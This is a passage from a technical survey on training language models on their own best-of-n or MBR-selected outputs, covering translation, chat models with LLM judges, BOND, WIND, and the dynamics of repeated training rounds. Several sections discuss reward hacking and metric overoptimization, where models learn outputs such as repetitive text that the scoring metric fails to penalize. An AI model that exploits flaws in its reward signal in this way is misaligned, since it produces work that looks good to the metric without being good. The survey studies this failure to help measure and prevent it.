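| 0.7 | 16.4 | 63.3 | 77.7 |
| 0.9 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 77.9 |

With weak regularization, BLEURT rose by more than 4 points while BLEU and COMET-22 fell sharply. Yang and colleagues noticed that these models tended to produce repetitive text, which BLEURT evidently did not penalize. A developer who tuned $\beta$ by BLEURT alone would have chosen 0.3, one of the worst settings on the other two metrics.

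A student can acquire a metric error at least as bad as those in the selected outputs. SFT keeps the student close to text the teacher produced. DPO and CPO widen the gap between chosen and rejected translations, which may lead to text unlike either of them.

The study had no human evaluation. Yang and colleagues relied mainly on BLEURT because raters in 2022 had preferred translations selected with it. But those raters judged translations selected from an unchanged model's outputs, and the $\beta$ test shows that BLEURT can be much less reliable for a model trained on its preferences. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) applies the same approach to the related task of marking errors in a translation. It trains with DPO on the best and worst MBR candidates so that greedy search can replace MBR decoding.

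### Several selected translations per sentence

Another way to use more of the ranking is to train on several of its top translations. *Don't Throw Away Data* (Wang, Briakou et al., 2024) sampled 256 candidates per sentence from PaLM-2 teachers of various sizes and ranked them by MBR score, with BLEURT as the metric. It then used SFT to train smaller PaLM-2 students on the top 5 to 40. The table shows English–German results for the smallest student with the smallest teacher.

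| Training data per sentence | BLEU | chrF | BLEURT | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search output | 19.5 | 49.1 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
| Best MBR output | 16.2 | 46.9 | 62.5 | 74.3 |
| Top 5 MBR outputs | 19.5 | 50.1 | 64.7 | 77.1 |
| Top 40 MBR outputs | 20.9 | 51.2 | 65.6 | 78.4 |

Training on only the best MBR output raised BLEURT by 2.6 points and COMET-22 by 0.4, but lowered BLEU by 3.3. This closely resembles the pattern that MBR decoding itself produces. Training on 40 outputs raised all four scores well above those of the student trained on beam search outputs. The pattern was the same on Wikipedia text, which differs from the news in the training data.

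The number of translations alone doesn't explain this, since training on up to 40 random samples did only about as well as training on beam search output. A likelier explanation is that the best-scoring translation scores highest partly by luck, while 40 good translations of one sentence have more meaning in common than chance wording. This explanation would fit the idea that student models avoid erratic metric errors more easily than systematic ones, though Wang and colleagues did not test it.

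The benefit of training on more MBR outputs per sentence was smaller for larger students. The case closest to self-training used an already fine-tuned student the same size as its teacher. This student scored 77.5 on BLEURT with one MBR output per sentence and 77.3 with 40, while the teacher scored 75.5. One selected translation per sentence may therefore be enough when the student and teacher are the same size.

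A stronger teacher didn't always produce a better student either. With 40 outputs per sentence, the smallest student scored 70.2 on BLEURT after learning from the smallest teacher and 67.6 after learning from the largest, although the largest teacher translated better by more than 4 points. Training with the smallest teacher first and a larger one afterwards helped slightly.

Using 40 outputs adds little to the scoring compute, because MBR decoding has already ranked all the candidates. Training on them took 1.7 to 7.8 times as many steps as training on beam search output, depending on the models. But it reached similar quality to training on the single best output with only about a third as many source sentences.

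### Large language models as students

Most of these students were small or weak by current standards, so it was unclear whether a strong language model could still learn from its own selections. Finkelstein, Vilar and Freitag (2024) tested this with PaLM-2 Bison in *Introducing the NewsPaLM MBR and QE Dataset*. They used the model to translate about a million news sentences in each direction between English and German, with 512 candidates per sentence and BLEURT as the utility metric. They then fine-tuned the same model on the selected translations.

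On WMT's 2023 test data, the COMET-22 score rose from 84.5 to 85.6 for English–German and from 85.4 to 86.3 for German–English. The MetricX error score fell from 1.62 to 1.14 for English–German and from 2.25 to 1.91 for German–English. Scores improved in every domain and for both short and long texts, although the training data were single sentences, mostly from news. Because BLEURT was used to select the translations, the improvement on MetricX is some evidence that the gains are not limited to the selection metric.

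The comparison slightly favors the method because PaLM-2 worked from a prompt with five example translations before fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from specializing in translation at all. Fine-tuning PaLM-2 on its own greedy translations would have settled this, but the experiment included a greedy control only for a smaller model with 602 million parameters. For that model, training on PaLM-2's greedy translations gave a COMET-22 score of 81.5 for English–German, and training on its MBR selections gave 82.7. Without a score for PaLM-2 with MBR decoding, we can't calculate the share of the decoding gain that training recovered.

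When the smaller model learned to translate from scratch, training on greedy translations worked better than training on selected ones (81.7 against 79.7). The researchers suspect that selected translations are freer and therefore harder to learn from. Training on greedy translations first and then on selected ones gave 82.8, while the reverse order gave 81.5.

By 2026, training on selected translations had become one stage in building larger systems. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), by the Google Translate Research Team, describes open translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, based on Gemma 3. For each language pair, the team used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the teacher and chose source texts where a sampled Gemini translation outscored the greedy one by the most on MetricX-24-QE. Gemini then translated each chosen text 128 times, and the team kept the translations that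 scored best on the same metric. This procedure finds texts where selection helps most, but perhaps also texts where the metric is most prone to error.

The team ran SFT on these selections together with human translations and general instructions, then applied reinforcement learning. The rewards included MetricX-24-QE again, as well as a model that marks translation errors, a judge of naturalness, and chrF scored against the selected translations. For the largest model, the average MetricX error score over 55 language pairs fell from 4.04 to 3.09, and COMET-22 rose from 83.1 to 84.4.

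Professional translators compared the largest model with the original Gemma 3 of the same size in ten language pairs. The largest model made fewer or less serious errors in seven of them. Its MQM error score fell from 4.7 to 3.1 for English–Marathi and from 2.5 to 1.8 for English–Italian. The models were about equal in the two pairs with German as the target language. For English–German, the MetricX error score fell from 1.63 to 1.19, but the translators' MQM score went from 2.2 to 2.3.

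For Japanese–English, the trained model was worse, at 13.4 against 11.6. Mistranslated names caused this, while other kinds of error became less common. In 2024, MBR decoding with MetricX similarly made Gemini's Chinese–English translations more fluent but less accurate. The team published no human ratings of the model between SFT and reinforcement learning, so the wrong names could come from the selected translations, the reinforcement learning rewards, or both.

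## Does training on selected outputs work beyond translation?

Two good answers to a chat prompt may have little wording in common, so agreement among a model's outputs might be a weaker sign of quality in chat than in translation. Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) tested MBR decoding on chat models in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, using an LLM judge as the utility metric. Selection improved the answers, and training could reproduce most or all of the gain, but only when it used the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones.

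### Selecting answers with an LLM judge

The experiment covered five chat models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Each model produced 30 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.3, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2 scored them from 1 to 5. It scored each answer on its own for best-of-n and against the others for MBR decoding.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4o compared the selected answers with GPT-4's on 805 prompts. The table gives length-corrected win rates in percent. ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and BERTScore involve no judgement of quality.

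| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 14.4 | 19.0 | 22.8 | 34.4 | 42.7 | – |
| Best-of-30 with Prometheus | 16.4 | 20.8 | 25.0 | 35.5 | 44.3 | 1.7 |
| MBR with ROUGE | 16.2 | 20.0 | 24.7 | 35.4 | 43.7 | 1.3 |
| MBR with BERTScore | 16.2 | 20.5 | 24.4 | 35.7 | 44.0 | 1.5 |
| MBR with Prometheus | 17.7 | 23.4 | 26.2 | 37.9 | 46.0 | 3.6 |

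MBR decoding with Prometheus gained about twice as much as best-of-n with the same judge. A small judge could improve the output of models ten times its size. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the gains levelled off at about 20 candidates.

However, greedy decoding was a rather weak baseline. On the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, a single answer drawn by nucleus sampling with p = 0.5 scored 1.5 points higher on average. On the same two models, best-of-30 gained 2.1 points over greedy decoding and MBR decoding gained 3.4. Much of the apparent benefit of best-of-n may therefore come from sampling rather than selection.

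The advantage of MBR decoding held for all six judges that Wu and colleagues tried. The next table shows the mean gain over greedy decoding on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4o scored from 1 to 10.

| Judge | Best-of-30 | MBR decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| JudgeLM, 7B | −0.01 | 0.22 |
| JudgeLM, 33B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
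| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.06 | 0.41 |

### Why MBR decoding beat best-of-n

Wu and colleagues suggest that LLM judges may be poor at scoring an answer without a reference to compare it with, as earlier studies had found, or that the averaging in MBR decoding may reduce the effect of the judge's individual mistakes. They left both explanations for future work.

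When Llama 3 was the judge, increasing its size from 8 to 70 billion parameters improved MBR decoding but not best-of-n, which is indirect evidence that scoring without a reference was the bottleneck. The results with ROUGE and BERTScore suggest that agreement among the answers is useful by itself, although one of the text-similarity models tested as a utility metric made the answers worse.

A third possible explanation is that Prometheus gives only whole-number scores. With five possible scores for 30 answers, many answers must tie, and best-of-n can't tell the tied ones apart. MBR decoding averages 30 scores for each answer, and that average has over 100 possible values. It also used about 900 judge calls per prompt, while best-of-n used 30. A direct test would be to have the judge score each answer 30 times without a reference and average the results. If best-of-n then matched MBR decoding,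 references would not be the reason for the difference.

Best-of-n is not inherently weaker than MBR decoding. With Starling-RM-7B, a reward model that gives continuous scores, best-of-30 gained 0.34 points on MT-Bench, slightly more than MBR decoding with the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus. Starling also does better than Prometheus on a benchmark of chat judgements, so its advantage may come from finer scores, more accurate judgements or both.

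### Training on the selected answers

For the training experiments, Wu and colleagues started from the base versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They ran SFT on 3,000 conversations from UltraChat, a dataset written by GPT-3.5. The resulting model then produced 12 answers to each of 3,000 new prompts, and Prometheus ranked them by MBR score. The researchers used DPO to train the model on pairs of the best and worst answers. They repeated this twice, each time with new prompts and the latest model.

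| Model and decoding | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, greedy | 5.2 | 8.2 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| SFT model, MBR over 30 candidates | 10.0 | 13.6 | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| SFT on 12,000 UltraChat conversations, greedy | 6.4 | 9.4 | 5.55 | 6.26 |
| DPO on best-of-n pairs, three rounds, greedy | 6.4 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| DPO on MBR pairs, one round, greedy | 5.7 | 10.8 | 5.78 | 6.48 |
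| DPO on MBR pairs, two rounds, greedy | 7.2 | 13.9 | 6.11 | 6.73 |
| DPO on MBR pairs, three rounds, greedy | 8.9 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |

After three rounds of training, a single greedy answer achieved 77 percent of the AlpacaEval gain from MBR decoding for the smaller model and 132 percent for the larger one. On MT-Bench, scored here on the first turn only, both trained models did better than MBR decoding. Scores on four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most one point, so the training did little visible damage elsewhere.

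Training on the selected outputs also made generation much faster. Even with 12 candidates, MBR decoding needs over 100 judge calls per prompt, and Prometheus writes an explanation before each score. These calls took most of the time on two A100 GPUs. The trained model matched MBR decoding at far higher throughput, although it took somewhat longer per prompt than the SFT model because it wrote longer answers. Speculative decoding, a faster way of generating text, saved much less time. With Llama 3 70B as both generator and judge, it cut MBR decoding from 59 to 53 seconds.

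Both selection and training helped less with reasoning than with writing. Wu and colleagues suspect that selection helped less because a pool contains fewer correct answers to hard questions and the judge has trouble recognizing them. After training, performance on maths questions was unchanged for the 7-billion-parameter model and fell for the 13-billion one. They attribute this to the training prompts, only about 0.1 percent of which were maths problems. Neither explanation has been tested by changing the judge or the mix of prompts, and AlpacaEval contains only about 26 maths questions, so the difference between reasoning and writing is uncertain.

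### How far to trust the judges

Every automatic evaluation used GPT-4o as the judge, and Prometheus belongs to a family of judges trained on the evaluations of stronger language models. The two could share preferences, as related translation metrics do. Wu and colleagues argue that any such bias is not strong, because the MBR scores correlated only weakly with GPT-4o's scores (0.05 to 0.14, depending on the judge used for MBR). But a weak correlation over ordinary answers doesn't rule out shared errors on the few answers that selection picks. In translation, MBR decoding with Prometheus 2 raised the Prometheus score but lowered the COMET score.

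Some of the advantage of MBR pairs on MT-Bench may reflect longer answers. Each round of DPO on MBR pairs made the answers longer, while DPO on best-of-n pairs lengthened them only slightly, and MT-Bench, unlike AlpacaEval, doesn't correct for length.

A small human study supports the training results better than the selection results. Four volunteers made 60 comparisons for each pair of methods. For Llama 2 70B, they preferred MBR decoding 18 times and greedy decoding 10 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They preferred the final 13-billion-parameter model 28 times and its SFT starting point 6 times. When training used best-of-n pairs, the count was 20 to 7. The volunteers did not compare the trained model with MBR decoding, so only GPT-4o's judgments support the claim that training outperforms selection.

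### Why plain SFT did worse than in translation

Wu and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model by SFT on the best MBR answers, using the same prompts and number of rounds as for DPO. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 5.2 percent to 5.5, then 6.8, and ended at 6.5, an overall gain 27 percent as large as the gain from MBR decoding. This comparison of SFT and DPO on the same model, which the translation studies lacked, favours DPO. The two methods were almost equal on AlpacaEval after one round, but DPO did better in later rounds.

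Wu and colleagues conclude that the model benefits from contrasting its best and worst answers. The experiment supports this, but the two methods also used different learning rates and numbers of passes over the data. After the first round, they also trained on different answers.

The contrast with translation may also be smaller than it looks, because the chat experiment used only 9,000 prompts. In translation, SFT on MBR outputs worked with 200,000 source sentences but recovered little of the gain with 30,000. It remains a guess whether chat models would also benefit from more data, or from training on several good outputs per prompt, which helped small translation models.

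A difference between two loss functions offers a more general explanation. SFT on the winners of best-of-n minimizes the forward KL divergence from the best-of-n distribution to the model, while reinforcement learning methods can minimize the backward one:

$$\text{forward: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{backward: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}})$$

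The forward divergence averages over the selected outputs and penalizes the model for making them unlikely. The backward divergence averages over the model's own outputs and penalizes it for producing ones that selection rarely returns. Best-of-8 returns an output from the worst tenth of a model's outputs only when all eight draws fall in that tenth, which has probability $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million. If a trained model otherwise imitates best-of-8 perfectly but still produces these outputs 5 percent of the time, its forward divergence is only 0.05 nats, while its backward divergence is 0.72 nats. SFT therefore does little to stop the model from producing rare bad answers.

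### Rejection sampling and its relatives

Developers nevertheless often use SFT on selected outputs to build chat models, and call it rejection sampling. Lambert describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning, and lists WebGPT and Llama 2 among the systems that used it. Developers typically sample 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.7 to 1.0, score them with a reward model and fine-tune on the best.

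Training on the best outputs can mean using the top answer to each prompt, which imitates best-of-n, or the top answers overall. In an example from Lambert with five prompts and four answers each, taking the top five overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another. Selecting overall assumes that scores are comparable across prompts, which training a reward model on pairwise comparisons doesn't ensure.

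*RAFT* (2023) repeats this in rounds. The current model answers a batch of prompts, a reward model picks the best of K answers to each, and SFT on those answers produces the model for the next round. Because the method uses only the order of the rewards, their scale doesn't matter. ReST (2023) separates the work into offline stages. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), one stage adds the model's samples to a dataset, and another uses that dataset to improve the model.

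Later variants differ in whether each round of training restarts from the original weights or continues from the latest ones. *B-STaR* (2024) compares the two approaches. Restarting keeps updates from accumulating across rounds, but earlier rounds still influence the result because the new training samples come from the latest model.

Learning only from good samples can be enough for problems with checkable answers. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that RAFT, which learns this way, matched or outperformed PPO and iterative DPO on reasoning tasks. This limits the conclusion from Wu and colleagues that self-training benefits most from contrast. The reasoning tasks rewarded correct answers, whereas Wu and colleagues used noisy judgments from Prometheus and ran their SFT loop for only three rounds. It is unknown which of these differences matters.

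### Training to match best-of-n directly

Four methods train a model toward the best-of-n distribution, or toward the distribution that repeated best-of-n converges to, without relying on SFT alone. They differ mainly in their loss and in how they determine an output's rank among the model's possible outputs.

| Method | Loss | Source of rank information | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoNBoN | SFT on the best output plus a DPO-type loss on best and worst | Order within the pool | One stage, fixed n |
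| Variational best-of-n | Backward KL | Rank among reference outputs | One stage, fixed n |
| BOND | Forward and backward KL | Comparison with sampled outputs | Best-of-n of a moving model |
| WIND | Regression on wins and losses | One comparison with a second sample | Rounds, with the original model as an anchor |

BoNBoN, from Gui and colleagues, adds a contrast to SFT. Because it trains on the best and worst of n samples, the pool itself supplies the ranks. The best-of-n formula also determines how far apart the two should move. Relative to the reference policy, the log-probability of the best output should rise above that of the worst by an average of

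$$(n-1)\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

The gap is 1 nat for two samples and about 18 for eight. A pairwise loss can use this gap as a target, which ordinary DPO lacks. In the dialogue experiment, BoNBoN was the trained model that reached a high win rate without a large change in response length.

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) train a model to minimize the backward KL divergence between its output distribution and that of best-of-n sampling. For long texts, this amounts to reinforcement learning with the logarithm of an output's rank as the reward. Best-of-n sampling did best on summarization and on generating text with a required property. Their method came closest to it and outperformed models trained with the standard RLHF objective.

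BOND, from Sessa and colleagues, minimizes a weighted sum of both divergences. The forward part is SFT on best-of-n winners, and the backward part is a reinforcement learning update on the model's own samples. To estimate an output's rank, BOND draws other outputs from the reference policy and counts how many score no higher. When n is large, small errors in this estimate have large effects. If an output's true rank is 0.90 and the estimate is 0.85, best-of-16 weighting gives it less than half the probability it should have.

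In a summarization test with n = 8, weighting the two divergences equally brought the model closer to best-of-n on both than training on either one alone. Training on the forward divergence alone, which is plain SFT on the winners, produced lower-ranked outputs. This is more evidence that the weakness of SFT is not limited to Llama 2 or Prometheus.

Sessa and colleagues then made the method cheaper by imitating only best-of-2, but of an anchor model that slowly follows the one in training. This version, J-BOND, draws one output from the model and two from the anchor for each prompt. SFT uses the better anchor output. The reinforcement learning part gives the model's output a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both anchor outputs, and 0 otherwise. For an output of rank $p$, the average reward is

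$$-(1-p)^2\,\log 16$$

At the median, this equals $\log 0.5$, exactly the reward that best-of-n implies. It is also close for an output at the 10th percentile (−2.2 instead of −2.3), but too high at the 1st (−2.7 instead of −4.6). Two samples are therefore enough for a rough version of the method.

WIND, from Yang and colleagues, replaces the logarithm of the rank with the rank itself, which is easier to estimate. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes two answers to a prompt, $y$ and $y'$. A preference model supplies $v$, which is 1 if $y$ wins and 0 if it loses. The simplest version of WIND then minimizes

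$$\left(\log\pi_\theta(y) \;-\; \frac{\log\pi_t(y)+\beta\eta\,\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\eta\,v}{1+\beta\eta}\;-\;c(x)\right)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the update, $\beta$ the pull towards the original model, and $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. Squared error is lowest when the prediction equals the average. If an answer beats 70 percent of the model's other answers, the comparisons are all 0 or 1, but the regression aims for 0.7. Training therefore does the averaging that BOND does with extra samples.

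### Do these methods beat standard reinforcement learning?

The clearest comparison is between J-BOND and REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, on a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters. Sessa and colleagues tried REINFORCE with four strengths of KL penalty, and J-BOND reached a higher reward than all four at a given KL divergence. Google also used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1. But the comparison measured reward with the same reward model used in training, and the overoptimization experiments showed that KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing methods. It is still unknown whether people would prefer J-BOND's answers to REINFORCE's.

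Sessa and colleagues conjecture that a rank-based reward is harder to exploit. The top-ranked output gets the same reward however high its score is, which should help when a reward model exaggerates differences between outputs. It can't help when a flawed output ranks first, as the worthless 1 percent did in the earlier best-of-n example.

Yang and colleagues compared WIND with a variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, another method in which a model learns by competing with itself. They did not test PPO or REINFORCE. All three methods started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and used 20,000 prompts per round. The table shows scores after the first and third rounds.

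| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 75.4 → 74.9 | 79.8 → 80.9 | 65.7 → 65.6 | 8.03 → 7.91 |
| J-BOND variant | 76.1 → 76.1 | 77.7 → 77.4 | 65.7 → 65.8 | 7.86 → 7.78 |
| WIND | 75.8 → 77.2 | 78.7 → 79.3 | 65.8 → 65.9 | 7.99 → 8.20 |

WIND improved on all four tests and also took less time, mainly because it generated fewer answers. Yang and colleagues' claim that the other two methods got worse with more rounds is only partly true, because SPPO improved steadily on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and most of the other changes are tiny. A difference of 0.2 or 0.3 points on MT-Bench is also weak evidence, since the test has only 80 conversations.

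In November 2026, Lambert cited several reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperforms DPO and its variants, partly because it trains on fresh samples. BOND and WIND also use fresh samples, which may explain some of their success, apart from any benefit of having best-of-n as the target.

### What repeated rounds do

Each round of training on selected outputs makes the next round's samples more alike. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analysed this loop for DPO and for IPO, a related method with a simpler solution. Under IPO, the next model is

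$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\alpha}\;e^{\,b\,W_t(y)}$$

Here $W_t(y)$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to an output from that round's training samples, and $b$ is the strength of the update. $\alpha$ sets how much the reference policy is updated toward the latest model. When $\alpha$ is 0, the reference policy stays the original one, and when $\alpha$ is 1, each round uses the latest model as its reference.

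Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, equally likely at first, and that 75 percent of people prefer the first. With $b = 2$, the probability of the first answer changes as follows:

| Reference policy | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the original (α = 0) | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Mostly the latest (α = 0.9) | 62% | 79% | 96% | 99% |
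| Always the latest (α = 1) | 62% | 82% | 99% | 100% |

A quarter of people prefer the second answer, but it nearly or completely disappears in the last two cases. Keeping a tenth of the original reference in each round prevents total collapse, but the long-run effect is the same as that of a single update ten times as strong. Chen and colleagues prove that the same happens with more answers whenever preferences follow a consistent order.

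If preferences form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the model can instead swing from one answer to the next without settling. This starts once $b$ exceeds about 3 when there are three answers, each answer beats the next 75 percent of the time, $\alpha = 0.9$, and all samples come from the current model. Weaker updates, a fixed reference policy and some samples from an older model each make the training loop more stable.

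Chen and colleagues checked the theory by simulating 3,000 rounds on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They did not train a language model, and each simulated prompt had only four possible answers. Of about 5,000 sets of preferences, 118 contained cycles. Some of these cycles may have arisen because the researchers compared each pair of answers on a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness. Collapse therefore looks like the more common danger, but it is not known how fast it happens in a real model.

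Wu and colleagues used the latest model both to write the answers and as the starting point for DPO, a setup similar to the one in the last row of the table. Three rounds may have been too few to show the problem, and they did not measure how varied the answers were. As the experiments with inference-aware fine-tuning showed, a loss of variety would matter most to a developer who plans to select among the trained model's outputs.

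Repeated rounds of training also bring back reward hacking. If each round copied best-of-2 exactly, three rounds would equal best-of-8 and seven would equal best-of-128. In the earlier example with 1 percent worthless outputs, true quality would peak after three rounds and then fall sharply. Real training copies selection less exactly, but J-BOND's reward and KL divergence also kept rising throughout training, so a developer can't use either to decide when to stop. In translation, the decline was visible on a second metric by the second or third round.

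Filtering the training problems may help preserve the variety of a model's outputs. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, the largest gain in reward for a REINFORCE-type method came from dropping problems on which every sampled answer was wrong. Also dropping problems on which every answer was right gave a better balance between reward, KL divergence and the variety of outputs. Both filters require knowing which answers are correct. If an LLM judge grades the answers, a problem may look solved when all its answers share a flaw that the judge misses.
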